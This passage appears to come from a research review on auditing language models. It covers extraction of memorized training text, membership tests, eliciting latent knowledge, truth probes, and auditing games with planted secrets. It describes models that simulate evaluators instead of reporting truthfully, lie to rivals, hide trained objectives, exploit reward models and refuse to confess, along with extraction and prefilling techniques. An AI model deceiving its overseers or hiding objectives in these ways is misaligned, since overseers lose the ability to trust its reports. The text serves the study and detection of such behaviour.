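When the researchers removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new model still completed up to about 40 percent of them. The strictest filter they tried deleted any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. About 1 percent of the completions remained, which is still roughly 1,500 passages for the model with 1.6 billion parameters.

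Many of the surviving completions came from near-duplicates. Suppose the patient's letter exists in two versions, and the first says "daily" where the second says "once a day". A filter that removes exact matches of a passage containing "daily" removes the first version and leaves the second. A model trained on the second version may still complete the first, since the surrounding text is the same. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one.

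A filter can also miss short overlaps. If it removes documents that share 20 consecutive tokens with a passage, it will keep a document that shares only 15. Several such documents may together contain most of the passage, and the model can join the pieces.

Predictable patterns explain many of the remaining cases. A model that has learned to count in Roman numerals can continue a numbered list without having trained on that list. As the filters became stricter, the surviving completions shifted from famous quotations towards patterns like this. A model trained on different data could also complete a growing share of them, which suggests that completing these passages did not require memory of a particular document.

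The researchers found no case in which a model had composed an original passage that happened to match the removed text. But their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much text a far more capable model could complete from general knowledge.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages, and the model still completed 74.4 percent of them. Many of the passages that such models complete are software licences and other standard text, which websites reproduce with small variations. The completion rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of passage, and would probably be much lower for a private letter that exists in a single version.

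These results also show that a search of the training data can be misleading. The company could search for the exact text of the patient's letter and truthfully report finding nothing, even though its model can recite the letter.

A developer could deliberately train a model to reproduce a text without including any long passage of it in the training data. Liu and colleagues took short texts published too recently to be in a model's original training data, including part of a news article, made many corrupted copies of each, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, so no long run of the original survived. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original word for word, and larger models generally succeeded in more of these experiments. An auditor who searched for shared word sequences would find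 nothing, although the developer had made every copy from the original.

### Separating common text from memorized text

Counterfactual memorization would settle whether a completion depends on one particular passage, but it requires retraining the model without that passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They compare how probable the suffix is after its own prefix with how probable it is after other prefixes:

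ratio = P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*)

Here *s* is the suffix and *p* is its prefix. P(*s*) is the average probability of the suffix over all the prefixes in the training data. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large dataset, so the researchers estimate it from *c* randomly chosen prefixes *q*:

P(*s*) ≈ [ P(*s* | *q*₁) + P(*s* | *q*₂) + … + P(*s* | *q_c*) ] / *c*

Suppose a patient's hospital letter ends with "no known drug allergies". A model gives this phrase a probability of 60 percent after her details and an average of 20 percent after the openings of other letters. The ratio is only 3, so the phrase provides almost no evidence about her letter. An unusual list of drugs might have a probability of 30 percent after her details and 0.01 percent after other openings. The ratio is then 3,000, even though the model is less likely to produce the list than the allergy phrase.

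A passage counts as memorized under this measure if the probability of the suffix after its own prefix exceeds one threshold, so that someone could realistically extract it, and the ratio exceeds another. Tiwari and colleagues set the second threshold separately for each model, using the average ratio for phrases known to be easy to predict.

Each estimated average comes from 5,000 random prefixes. The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error can't exceed about 0.7 percentage points. That limit is little help for a rare suffix, whose true average may be thousands of times smaller. The actual error will usually be far below the limit, but a few unusual prefixes could still change the ratio a lot.

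The researchers checked the measure against retraining. They chose 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, each ending in a name, and trained models with and without each passage. The correlation between the ratio and counterfactual memorization, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.71. That is high enough to rank passages roughly, as the researchers recommend, but a single patient's case would need a more precise measure. The models had only 124 million parameters, and repeating the comparison on larger ones would take a great deal of compute.

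Tiwari and colleagues applied the measure to two families of pretrained models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that earlier methods would call memorized failed the new test, meaning their endings were statistically common. The 90 percent figure comes from four-token suffixes that were all names. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" had a ratio of only 3, while an obscure reference to members of the "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. Longer suffixes are harder to produce by chance, so the 90 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for whole paragraphs.

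Even among passages known to appear only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed the test. These passages had 50-token suffixes, but a document that is unique as a whole can still end with common wording, so length alone doesn't guarantee that a completion reflects memorization.

Larger models had more extractable passages, and more of them passed the new test, but the share that passed generally fell as models grew. An auditor can therefore expect to extract more passages from a larger model, but each is less likely to depend on a particular document. This is the clearest sign so far that better generalization makes extraction harder to interpret. The evidence is only moderately strong because the researchers recalculated the threshold for every model, which could account for some of the decline.

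Another limitation of the ratio is that it identifies endings that are common everywhere but misses endings that are predictable from their own prefix. Roman numerals, for example, are very likely to continue a list that has reached XL and very unlikely to follow a random web page. Their ratio is therefore huge, and the measure would count the list as memorized even if the model had only learned to count. Passages of this kind are the ones that survived Liu and colleagues' strictest filter.

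An auditor using the method needs token probabilities and prefixes that resemble the company's training data. The researchers tested it only on models that had not been further trained as chatbots, and they warn that such training could bias the estimate of P(*s*).

### Why membership scores and extraction disagree

Training records that a membership test flags with high confidence can still be impractical to extract. Hayes and colleagues checked this on one of their 140-million-parameter models, trained for a single epoch. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, of which 713 were members, and calculated the probability of extracting each one from its first 50 tokens. None of the members was extractable in practice. The easiest had a suffix probability of about 1 in 100,000, so someone would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing it.

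This is because a membership test measures how much training on a text changed its probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up. In the earlier LiRA example, the average loss on the letter was 3.00 nats per token for models trained without it and 2.90 for models trained with it. Over 50 tokens, that adds up to 5 nats, which makes the passage about 150 times more probable. A good membership test may well detect that change. But the probability has only risen from about 10⁻⁶⁵ to 10⁻⁶³, which is still far too low for anyone to ever see the model write the passage.

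Anyone can get a model to produce a stock paragraph that appears in a particular letter, but a membership test won't detect that the letter was in the training data if training on it made no difference to the model.

Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between membership scores and extractability, but they tested the relationship in only one direction, by looking for extractable texts among those with the highest membership scores. Calculating the membership scores of texts known to be extractable would have been equally informative. Such texts exist in fairly small models, including Liu and colleagues' smallest. Larger models memorize more, so the two measures could agree better in them.

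A model that can't reproduce the patient's letter may still contain a detectable trace of it, so a failed extraction wouldn't contradict a positive membership test. If the model does reproduce the letter, her expert may not need a membership test, provided he can rule out the innocent explanations.

### When extraction is proof

Many researchers accept a model's verbatim reproduction of a long, unusual passage as proof that it was trained on that passage, because it is very unlikely to write the same text by chance. Suppose a model that has never seen a patient's letter would give each token of her drug history a probability of 30 percent on average. The probability of it producing 50 such tokens in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. Even if an expert tried a million passages, there would be practically no chance of an accidental match.

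Tests on text that a model can't have memorized support this argument. Cooper and colleagues ran their procedure on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data was collected. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1 percent threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel from July 2025 on the four commercial services and recovered nothing. That control is weaker because it involved only one book, and the same procedure also failed on an older novel available in common training collections.

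Extracting a passage from a model can prove that the passage was in the training data without proving that a particular book was. In another control, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced text from four short stretches of the book, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had almost certainly memorized those words, but from other sources that Coates was also quoting.

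Liu and colleagues' experiments also limit the conclusion, since the training data may contain only altered copies of the passage. Extraction therefore doesn't prove that the company trained on this exact file. But altered copies are no defence against the charge that the company used the patient's information in some form, because somebody had to make them from the original. A patient will usually care about this broader charge, and an author might too, although the legal question could depend on exactly what the company copied.

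The patient's expert could reasonably choose a passage that is specific to her and exists nowhere outside her medical records. He would then calculate how probable the passage is under models that can't have trained on it, excluding anything he had put in the prompt. If he enters her age, her diagnosis and half of a standard drug combination, the model may supply the other half from medical knowledge. He could measure how often that happens with Ronaghi and colleagues' control, which uses the same prompt for similar patients who were not in the data. If the company's model then produced 50 unpredictable tokens from her letter, he would have strong evidence that the letter, or a close copy, was used in training, but he still wouldn't know who supplied it.

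Courts have begun to rule on memorized text, and evidence of extraction has already mattered. In two American cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges held in 2025 that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in those cases had no compelling evidence that the models could output their works. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music-rights society, that song lyrics can be infringing copies both when a model outputs them and when they are memorized inside it. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy. The two courts applied different laws, and they also made different findings of fact. The London court found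 that the model did not store the photographs, while the Munich court found that the lyrics were in the weights.

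## Why correct answers cannot show that a model reports what it knows

All the audits so far compare a model with a text that somebody has. The auditor has no such text for latent knowledge. Suppose no doctor has noticed that a common drug combination slowly damages some patients' kidneys, but after training on millions of letters, the clinical model's activations distinguish the patients it will harm. If the model answers that the combination has "no known interaction", nobody can mark the answer wrong.

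In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report such knowledge. They did not formally define "know" and kept to clear cases. For example, if a model correctly predicts all the visible consequences of a theft but answers that no theft took place, it probably "knows" that one did.

### The diamond and the camera

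Their main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, using a predictor that takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches through many plans, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan in which a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond would look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

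To predict the fake picture, though, the predictor had to infer that someone would tamper with the camera, so that information must be somewhere in its activations. The developers add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on situations where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly where people are unsure.

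Two different reporters would do well in this training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", translates the predictor's internal state into an answer. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people tell? | Honest reporter: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
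|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a crooked photograph | A crooked photograph of the diamond | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

The training data can include the crooked photograph, because people can see what is wrong with it, but not the perfect fake with a correct label, because the fake would fool the labelers. Both reporters therefore answer every training question correctly and have the same loss.

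Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a human, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then write down what really happened. Training would then penalize a reporter that simulated the second person. But a reporter could simulate a much more careful human, one who checks for every trick that people could invent. That reporter would pass this training and still answer wrongly when the system used a trick that no human could understand.

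### Why simplicity can favour either reporter

When two solutions have the same loss, training tends to find the simpler one. At first this seems to favour the honest reporter, because it only has to translate the concepts in the question, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The translation could be short if, for example, the predictor keeps track of objects and one part of its internal state gives the diamond's location.

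The translation gets longer as the predictor's way of representing the world becomes less like the human one. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, it has no single entry for the diamond, so the honest reporter has to search all those points. If the predictor represents atoms, the reporter also has to recognize which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. The human simulator stays the same size because the way people reason hasn't changed.

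Suppose that a model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe, and that translating from the predictor's picture takes 50 units if the picture consists of objects, 400 if it consists of molecules and 3,000 if it consists of physical fields. Simplicity then favours the honest reporter for objects and molecules, but the human simulator for fields.

Christiano and colleagues did not think a predictor built on fundamental physics was likely. They worried more about messy internal representations that match no human concepts, though they also thought language models might mostly use the same concepts as people. They rejected any training strategy for which they could describe one plausible failure. One plausible failure is a good reason not to rely on a strategy blindly, but it does not show how often the strategy would fail.

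### Two penalties and how they fail

Developers can also add a regularizer, a term in the training loss that penalizes some property of the model besides wrong answers. They aim to penalize a property that human simulators have and honest reporters lack.

An honest reporter and a human simulator may differ in how much they rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes what the thief does before it computes what the camera shows. An honest reporter can answer from the first result, but a human simulator needs the predicted video. Penalizing the reporter for how much of the computation it uses should therefore favour honesty.

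Christiano and colleagues found a case in which the penalty on computation favours the wrong reporter. A skilled thief rigs the camera in advance so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can already answer "yes", so it uses less computation than one that waits to find out whether the thief takes the diamond.

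The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for better ideas, with 197 entries and 32 prizes. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes one winning proposal, which imagines a thief who raises a screen showing a film of the untouched room. Raising it takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. What happens in the vault hardly differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers. The human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" because the video no longer shows the screen going up. Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

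This fails if small changes in the internal state can represent large changes in the world. A predictor might represent the vault as something like a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them is a tiny edit, but it should flip an honest reporter's answer, so the penalty would apply to the honest reporter for answering correctly.

### An impossibility theorem

These counterexamples deal with one proposal at a time. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a result about a whole class of training strategies. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what influences what. Some points in the graph are facts about the world, some are decisions and some are rewards. Applied to the vault, the main ones are:

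- *Y*, whether the diamond is in the vault
- *E*, what the human evaluator concludes from the video
- *D*, the answer that the model gives
- *U*, the reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 if it does not

A variable is observable for a decision-maker if an arrow leads directly from it to the decision, and latent otherwise. The evaluator sees the video but not the diamond, so *Y* is latent for the evaluator. The reward can therefore depend on the diamond only through the evaluator's beliefs about it.

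In this framework, an agent is a rule that specifies how to answer in any circumstances, including changed ones such as a broken camera. It is robustly capable on a set of circumstances if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can give an honest answer that is not truthful.

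Friedl and colleagues first show that, under some technical conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. But rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the agent honest if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose that when the video flickers in a certain way, the diamond is gone 60 percent of the time, but the evaluator says it is there 90 percent of the time. The honest answer, "gone", earns an average reward of 0.1, and "there" earns 0.9. With predictable mistakes like this in training, every robustly capable agent is a human simulator, which Friedl and colleagues call an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. Random mistakes do less damage, because an evaluator who errs one time in ten, with no pattern, still rewards the true answer most often.

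The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two goals: giving the answer that is most probably true, and giving the evaluator's answer.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals.
3. Somewhere outside the training data the evaluator is wrong, as with the perfect fake, and there the two goals call for different answers.
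4. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere is robustly capable in training, because it earns the highest possible reward there.
5. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may therefore produce this one.

So no such strategy can be certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

The proof depends heavily on how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may produce either. The last step therefore nearly restates the assumption, since a procedure that may produce any capable agent may produce a dishonest one. The proof is useful because it shows that a dishonest agent with a perfect training record always exists if the evaluator can be fooled somewhere outside the training data. Improving the feedback inside the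 training data does not rule out such an agent.

The theorem does not give the probability that training produces a human simulator. It holds whether that happens once in a million runs or nearly every time. It does not apply if developers have a sound reason to expect honesty, such as a proof that honest reporters are simpler for their kind of model, or if they use the model's internal state to distinguish honest reporters from human simulators. It also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the difficulty of translating a description of atoms into one of diamonds. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at about 50 percent. The theorem is compatible with that estimate because such a solution could use the model's internal state.

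### What better generalization hides

An auditor who grades a finished model's answers has the same problem as the evaluator. The auditor can use only questions whose answers can be checked, and an honest reporter and a perfect human simulator give the same answers to those questions. Token probabilities would not help if the simulator also copied the honest reporter's confidence.

An imperfect human simulator is easier to catch, because it sometimes misjudges what a person would conclude and gives an answer that people can see is wrong. Suppose that it gets a share *e* of the checkable questions wrong, independently of one another, while an honest reporter gets them all right. If a model answers *n* questions correctly, the evidence for honesty is

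likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Human simulator's error rate on checkable questions | Ratio after 500 correct answers | Ratio after 5,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 152 | more than 10²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 149 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a human simulator gets 1 percent of checkable questions wrong, 500 correct answers are strong evidence of honesty. If it gets only 0.1 percent wrong, the auditor needs ten times as many questions for about the same evidence. If it generalizes perfectly to new checkable questions, correct answers are no evidence of honesty, however many there are. Real honest reporters also make mistakes, which weakens the evidence further.

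Generalization therefore matters differently here than it does in membership tests. Both reporters could have a generalization gap of zero, doing as well on new checkable questions as on the training questions. They differ only on questions where nobody can measure the loss. Better generalization removes the mistakes that could have helped an auditor recognize a human simulator, though it doesn't make a model more likely to be one.

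### Reading the answer from the activations

Christiano and colleagues concluded that a solution would probably need information beyond the model's behaviour. The simplest tool is a truth probe, which requires white-box access. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are activations, and researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that true statements score high and false ones low. If the clinical model denied an interaction but the probe gave its denial a low score, the auditor would have reason to investigate. The theorem does not rule out this kind of evidence, because the probe uses the model's internal activations. But researchers usually fit a probe to statements they can check, so they have to ask how well the probe itself generalizes to those they can't.

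*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces the problem in a simple game where a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost all of them backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, which suggests that the model still represented the truth when it lied.

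This happens because, with an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. The labels therefore cannot show which of the two the probe has picked up, just as correct answers cannot distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator. In Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu instructed rather than trained to lie, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

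Fitting the probe to both kinds of conversation solved the problem, but this requires examples in which both the truth and the fact that the model is lying are known, and an auditor may have none. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. When Jayabahu changed the game so that the model had to infer the bit, none of the models lied reliably enough to repeat the main test.

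Probes have similar trouble on more natural material. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes fitted to simple factual statements that were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. In some early layers, they had an AUC near 0 on statements containing "not". The middle layers didn't have this problem, but an auditor who chose a layer by its score on the original statements could easily choose one of the early layers that did.

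The failure closest to a human simulator is sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer for one the user prefers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics. Probes fitted to one kind worked well on the others but did little better than guessing on sycophantic answers. A probe fitted to all the data together, including sycophantic answers, worked well on all of it. The information was therefore present, but researchers needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find it. Chatbot training seemed to make this harder. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes fitted to other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers before that training and 0.62 after it.

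Even a probe with a good AUC may catch few lies when false alarms are kept rare, a weakness it shares with many membership tests. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a benchmark of lies told by four models. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47 percent of any model's lies.

They also tried to detect knowledge from a model's activations. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed each with the same sentence denying any knowledge of the answer. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a direction for "knows the answer". This direction separated false denials from honest ones with identical wording on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. This is modest evidence that activations can reveal something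 the text does not.

Other methods use no human labels and look for answers that fit together according to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested one such method on the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while the method was right 80 percent of the time, as good as training on the correct labels. This supports the hope that people can get answers from a model that they could not have produced themselves. But the method failed on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that a natural way to sort poems.

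Truth may not be the most prominent distinction either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct. The researchers could see these failures because they had the right answers, so an auditor using the same methods on questions that nobody can check would not see them.

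### Training with a description of the evaluator

Another approach changes what the model learns about its feedback and leaves the activations alone. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. For example, a model might learn how to answer an evaluator described as careless and another described as fairly careful. After training, the developers tell the model that its evaluator is ideal, hoping it will use knowledge that the training evaluators would not have rewarded.

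Harris and colleagues tested this in two small experiments. In one, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, labelled with their slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. In the other, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and the reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied with how suggestible the evaluator was. The control models had no labels:

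| Measure | Without labels | With evaluator labels |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on political requests | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| Agreement with users' wrong sums | 47.9% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on the sums | 51.5% | 73.8% |

Randomly shuffled labels gave about the same results as no labels, so the gains came from the content of the labels and not from the extra text. But the original political model scored 82.0 percent for even-handedness before any training on slanted articles, so the method limited the damage from biased data without undoing it. On the sums, the average combines six training runs that learned to follow the labels with three that remained sycophantic.

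The arithmetic experiment is also easier than the vault. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the label. So for the less suggestible evaluators in training, the honest answer already earned a higher reward. The "strict" label used afterwards extended that pattern slightly. In the vault, no evaluator in the training data can recognize the perfect fake, so there is no such pattern to extend.

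The Alignment Research Center had raised this objection in 2022 to contest entries that trained models on a series of increasingly capable evaluators. A model could learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than any in the series, and that evaluator might still miss some kinds of tampering. Labelling each evaluator's level does not rule this out, because the model may learn only which answers go with the labels in its data. Its response to a label absent from the data, such as "ideal", still depends on how it generalizes. To test whether the model reports what it knows when given such a label, researchers need cases in which they know the answer and the evaluator does not. Some have created these cases by planting secrets in models.

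## Finding hidden knowledge and behaviour with and without access to internals

In an auditing game, researchers train a secret fact or behaviour into a model, and auditors try to find it. Because the researchers know the secret, they can check the auditors' answers, which nobody could do for a drug interaction that no doctor has noticed. They can also give auditors different kinds of access to the same model and compare the results. Researchers could train a copy of the clinical model to steer patients with HIV away from a certain drug and to deny doing so, then see whether auditors discover this behaviour. The impossibility theorem still applies, because auditors who find every planted secret might still miss something that no human knows.

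Samuel Marks and others ran a game of this kind in 2025. Their model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and hid that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. They reasoned that a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant might not keep it when writing as the user.

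Three of the four attempts succeeded, which shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four attempts on one model are too few to compare tools. People also can't repeat the audit, since they already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like.

### Three models with a secret

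Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used AI auditors to compare black-box and white-box tools on three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second followed instructions, such as to reply in Polish, that were written in a common computer encoding, but would not reveal their content. The third gave advice that fitted the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender.

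The auditor was always a smaller language model than the one it examined. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

Prefilling was the most effective black-box tool. The auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. A similar technique has the model write the user's message. Neither technique needs token probabilities, but the service has to let the auditor start the model's reply or have the model write the user's side of the conversation.

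The white-box tools read the model's activations. A language model computes in layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into predictions of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a middle layer, which gives a list of the words ranked highest at that stage. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of features, many of which match a recognizable topic or idea.

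When the auditor asked the models directly for their secrets, the results were:

| Secret | Prefilling and writing as the user | Logit lens and sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
| An encoded instruction | Success rate over 90% | Some improvement over reading the replies alone |
| The user's gender | Success rate over 90% | Some improvement over reading the replies alone |

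Prefilling failed to reveal the secret word partly because training had strongly suppressed the English word. It worked notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

The white-box tools helped more when the auditor asked the models ordinary questions. A model has to use its secret to give a hint or tailor its advice, so the secret shows up in its activations. It can refuse a direct question without using the secret. Cywiński and colleagues found that during such refusals the secret was only sometimes present in the activations, and this was especially true of the secret word. An auditor who wants to know whether the clinical model has stored a patient's diagnosis should therefore read its activations while it answers a question that depends on the diagnosis, such as which drugs suit her, and not only while it denies having information about her.

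A control supports the white-box results. The same tools did not help the auditor with the original models, before training on the secrets. The encoded instructions were a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some of them.

### Fifty-six models with a hidden behaviour

AuditBench tests many more tools and secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two of the four learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest, which penalized confessions as well as rewarding replies that kept the secret.

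The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | 35.5% |
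| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Text only | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with a helper model | Text only | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Text only | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Text only | 34.5–35.0% |
| Five white-box tools, on average | White-box | about 35% |

The helper model wrote many different prompts for the tool, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the investigator used the tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could have had the model continue raw text, it never did.

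Results varied widely between the white-box tools, whose average is calculated from the published results for each kind of model. Honesty steering, which is meant to make the model more honest by adding numbers to its activations, performed worst. It reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. More access can therefore make an auditor's results worse, because a noisy tool can distract the auditor from questions that would have worked.

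Even accurate information did not always help the investigator. One behaviour was to write programs that passed only the specific tests they would face. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases such clues were enough. With chat alone, the investigator found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with another white-box tool (which describes activations in plain language), and 15 with the best black-box tools.

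How the researchers had trained the models made at least as much difference as the choice of tool:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | About 34% for both |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

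Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the models in the top row and 22.2 percent for those in the bottom row. For the bottom-row models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The most successful black-box tool also worked best on models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour more than 80 percent of the time. For each behaviour, the researchers had written 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model showed it. The tool has the model continue raw text, much as an auditor would to extract training data, so it probably succeeded partly by getting the model to write more documents like these. Another tool, which has the model write as the user, worked in a similar way in one case. The hidden behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise, and the model revealed it by inventing users who said they worked there.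 Both tools therefore found the behaviour partly through traces of the training data, and a model that learned the same behaviour from more varied data might leave fewer of them.

These success rates would overstate how well an auditor would do if it had to make an accusation, because the investigator was not penalized for nine wrong guesses out of ten and every model had something to find. However, a more capable investigator might do better with every tool, including the white-box ones.

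### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A different white-box method has produced much better results, and the reason for its success matters for any audit of what a model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The auditor needs the weights of both models but none of the fine-tuning data. The method has four steps:

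1. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the secret.
2. For each of the first five tokens, he subtracts the original model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averages the difference over all the texts.
3. He converts the average difference into a list of related words, with a technique similar to the logit lens.
4. He adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which makes its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

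One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added the difference to its activations, it began to write baking instructions.

The researchers tested 33 models with planted facts or behaviours. An AI investigator examined each one, and another model graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5:

| What the investigator had | Broad subject or behaviour identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
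|---|---|---|
| Chat, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

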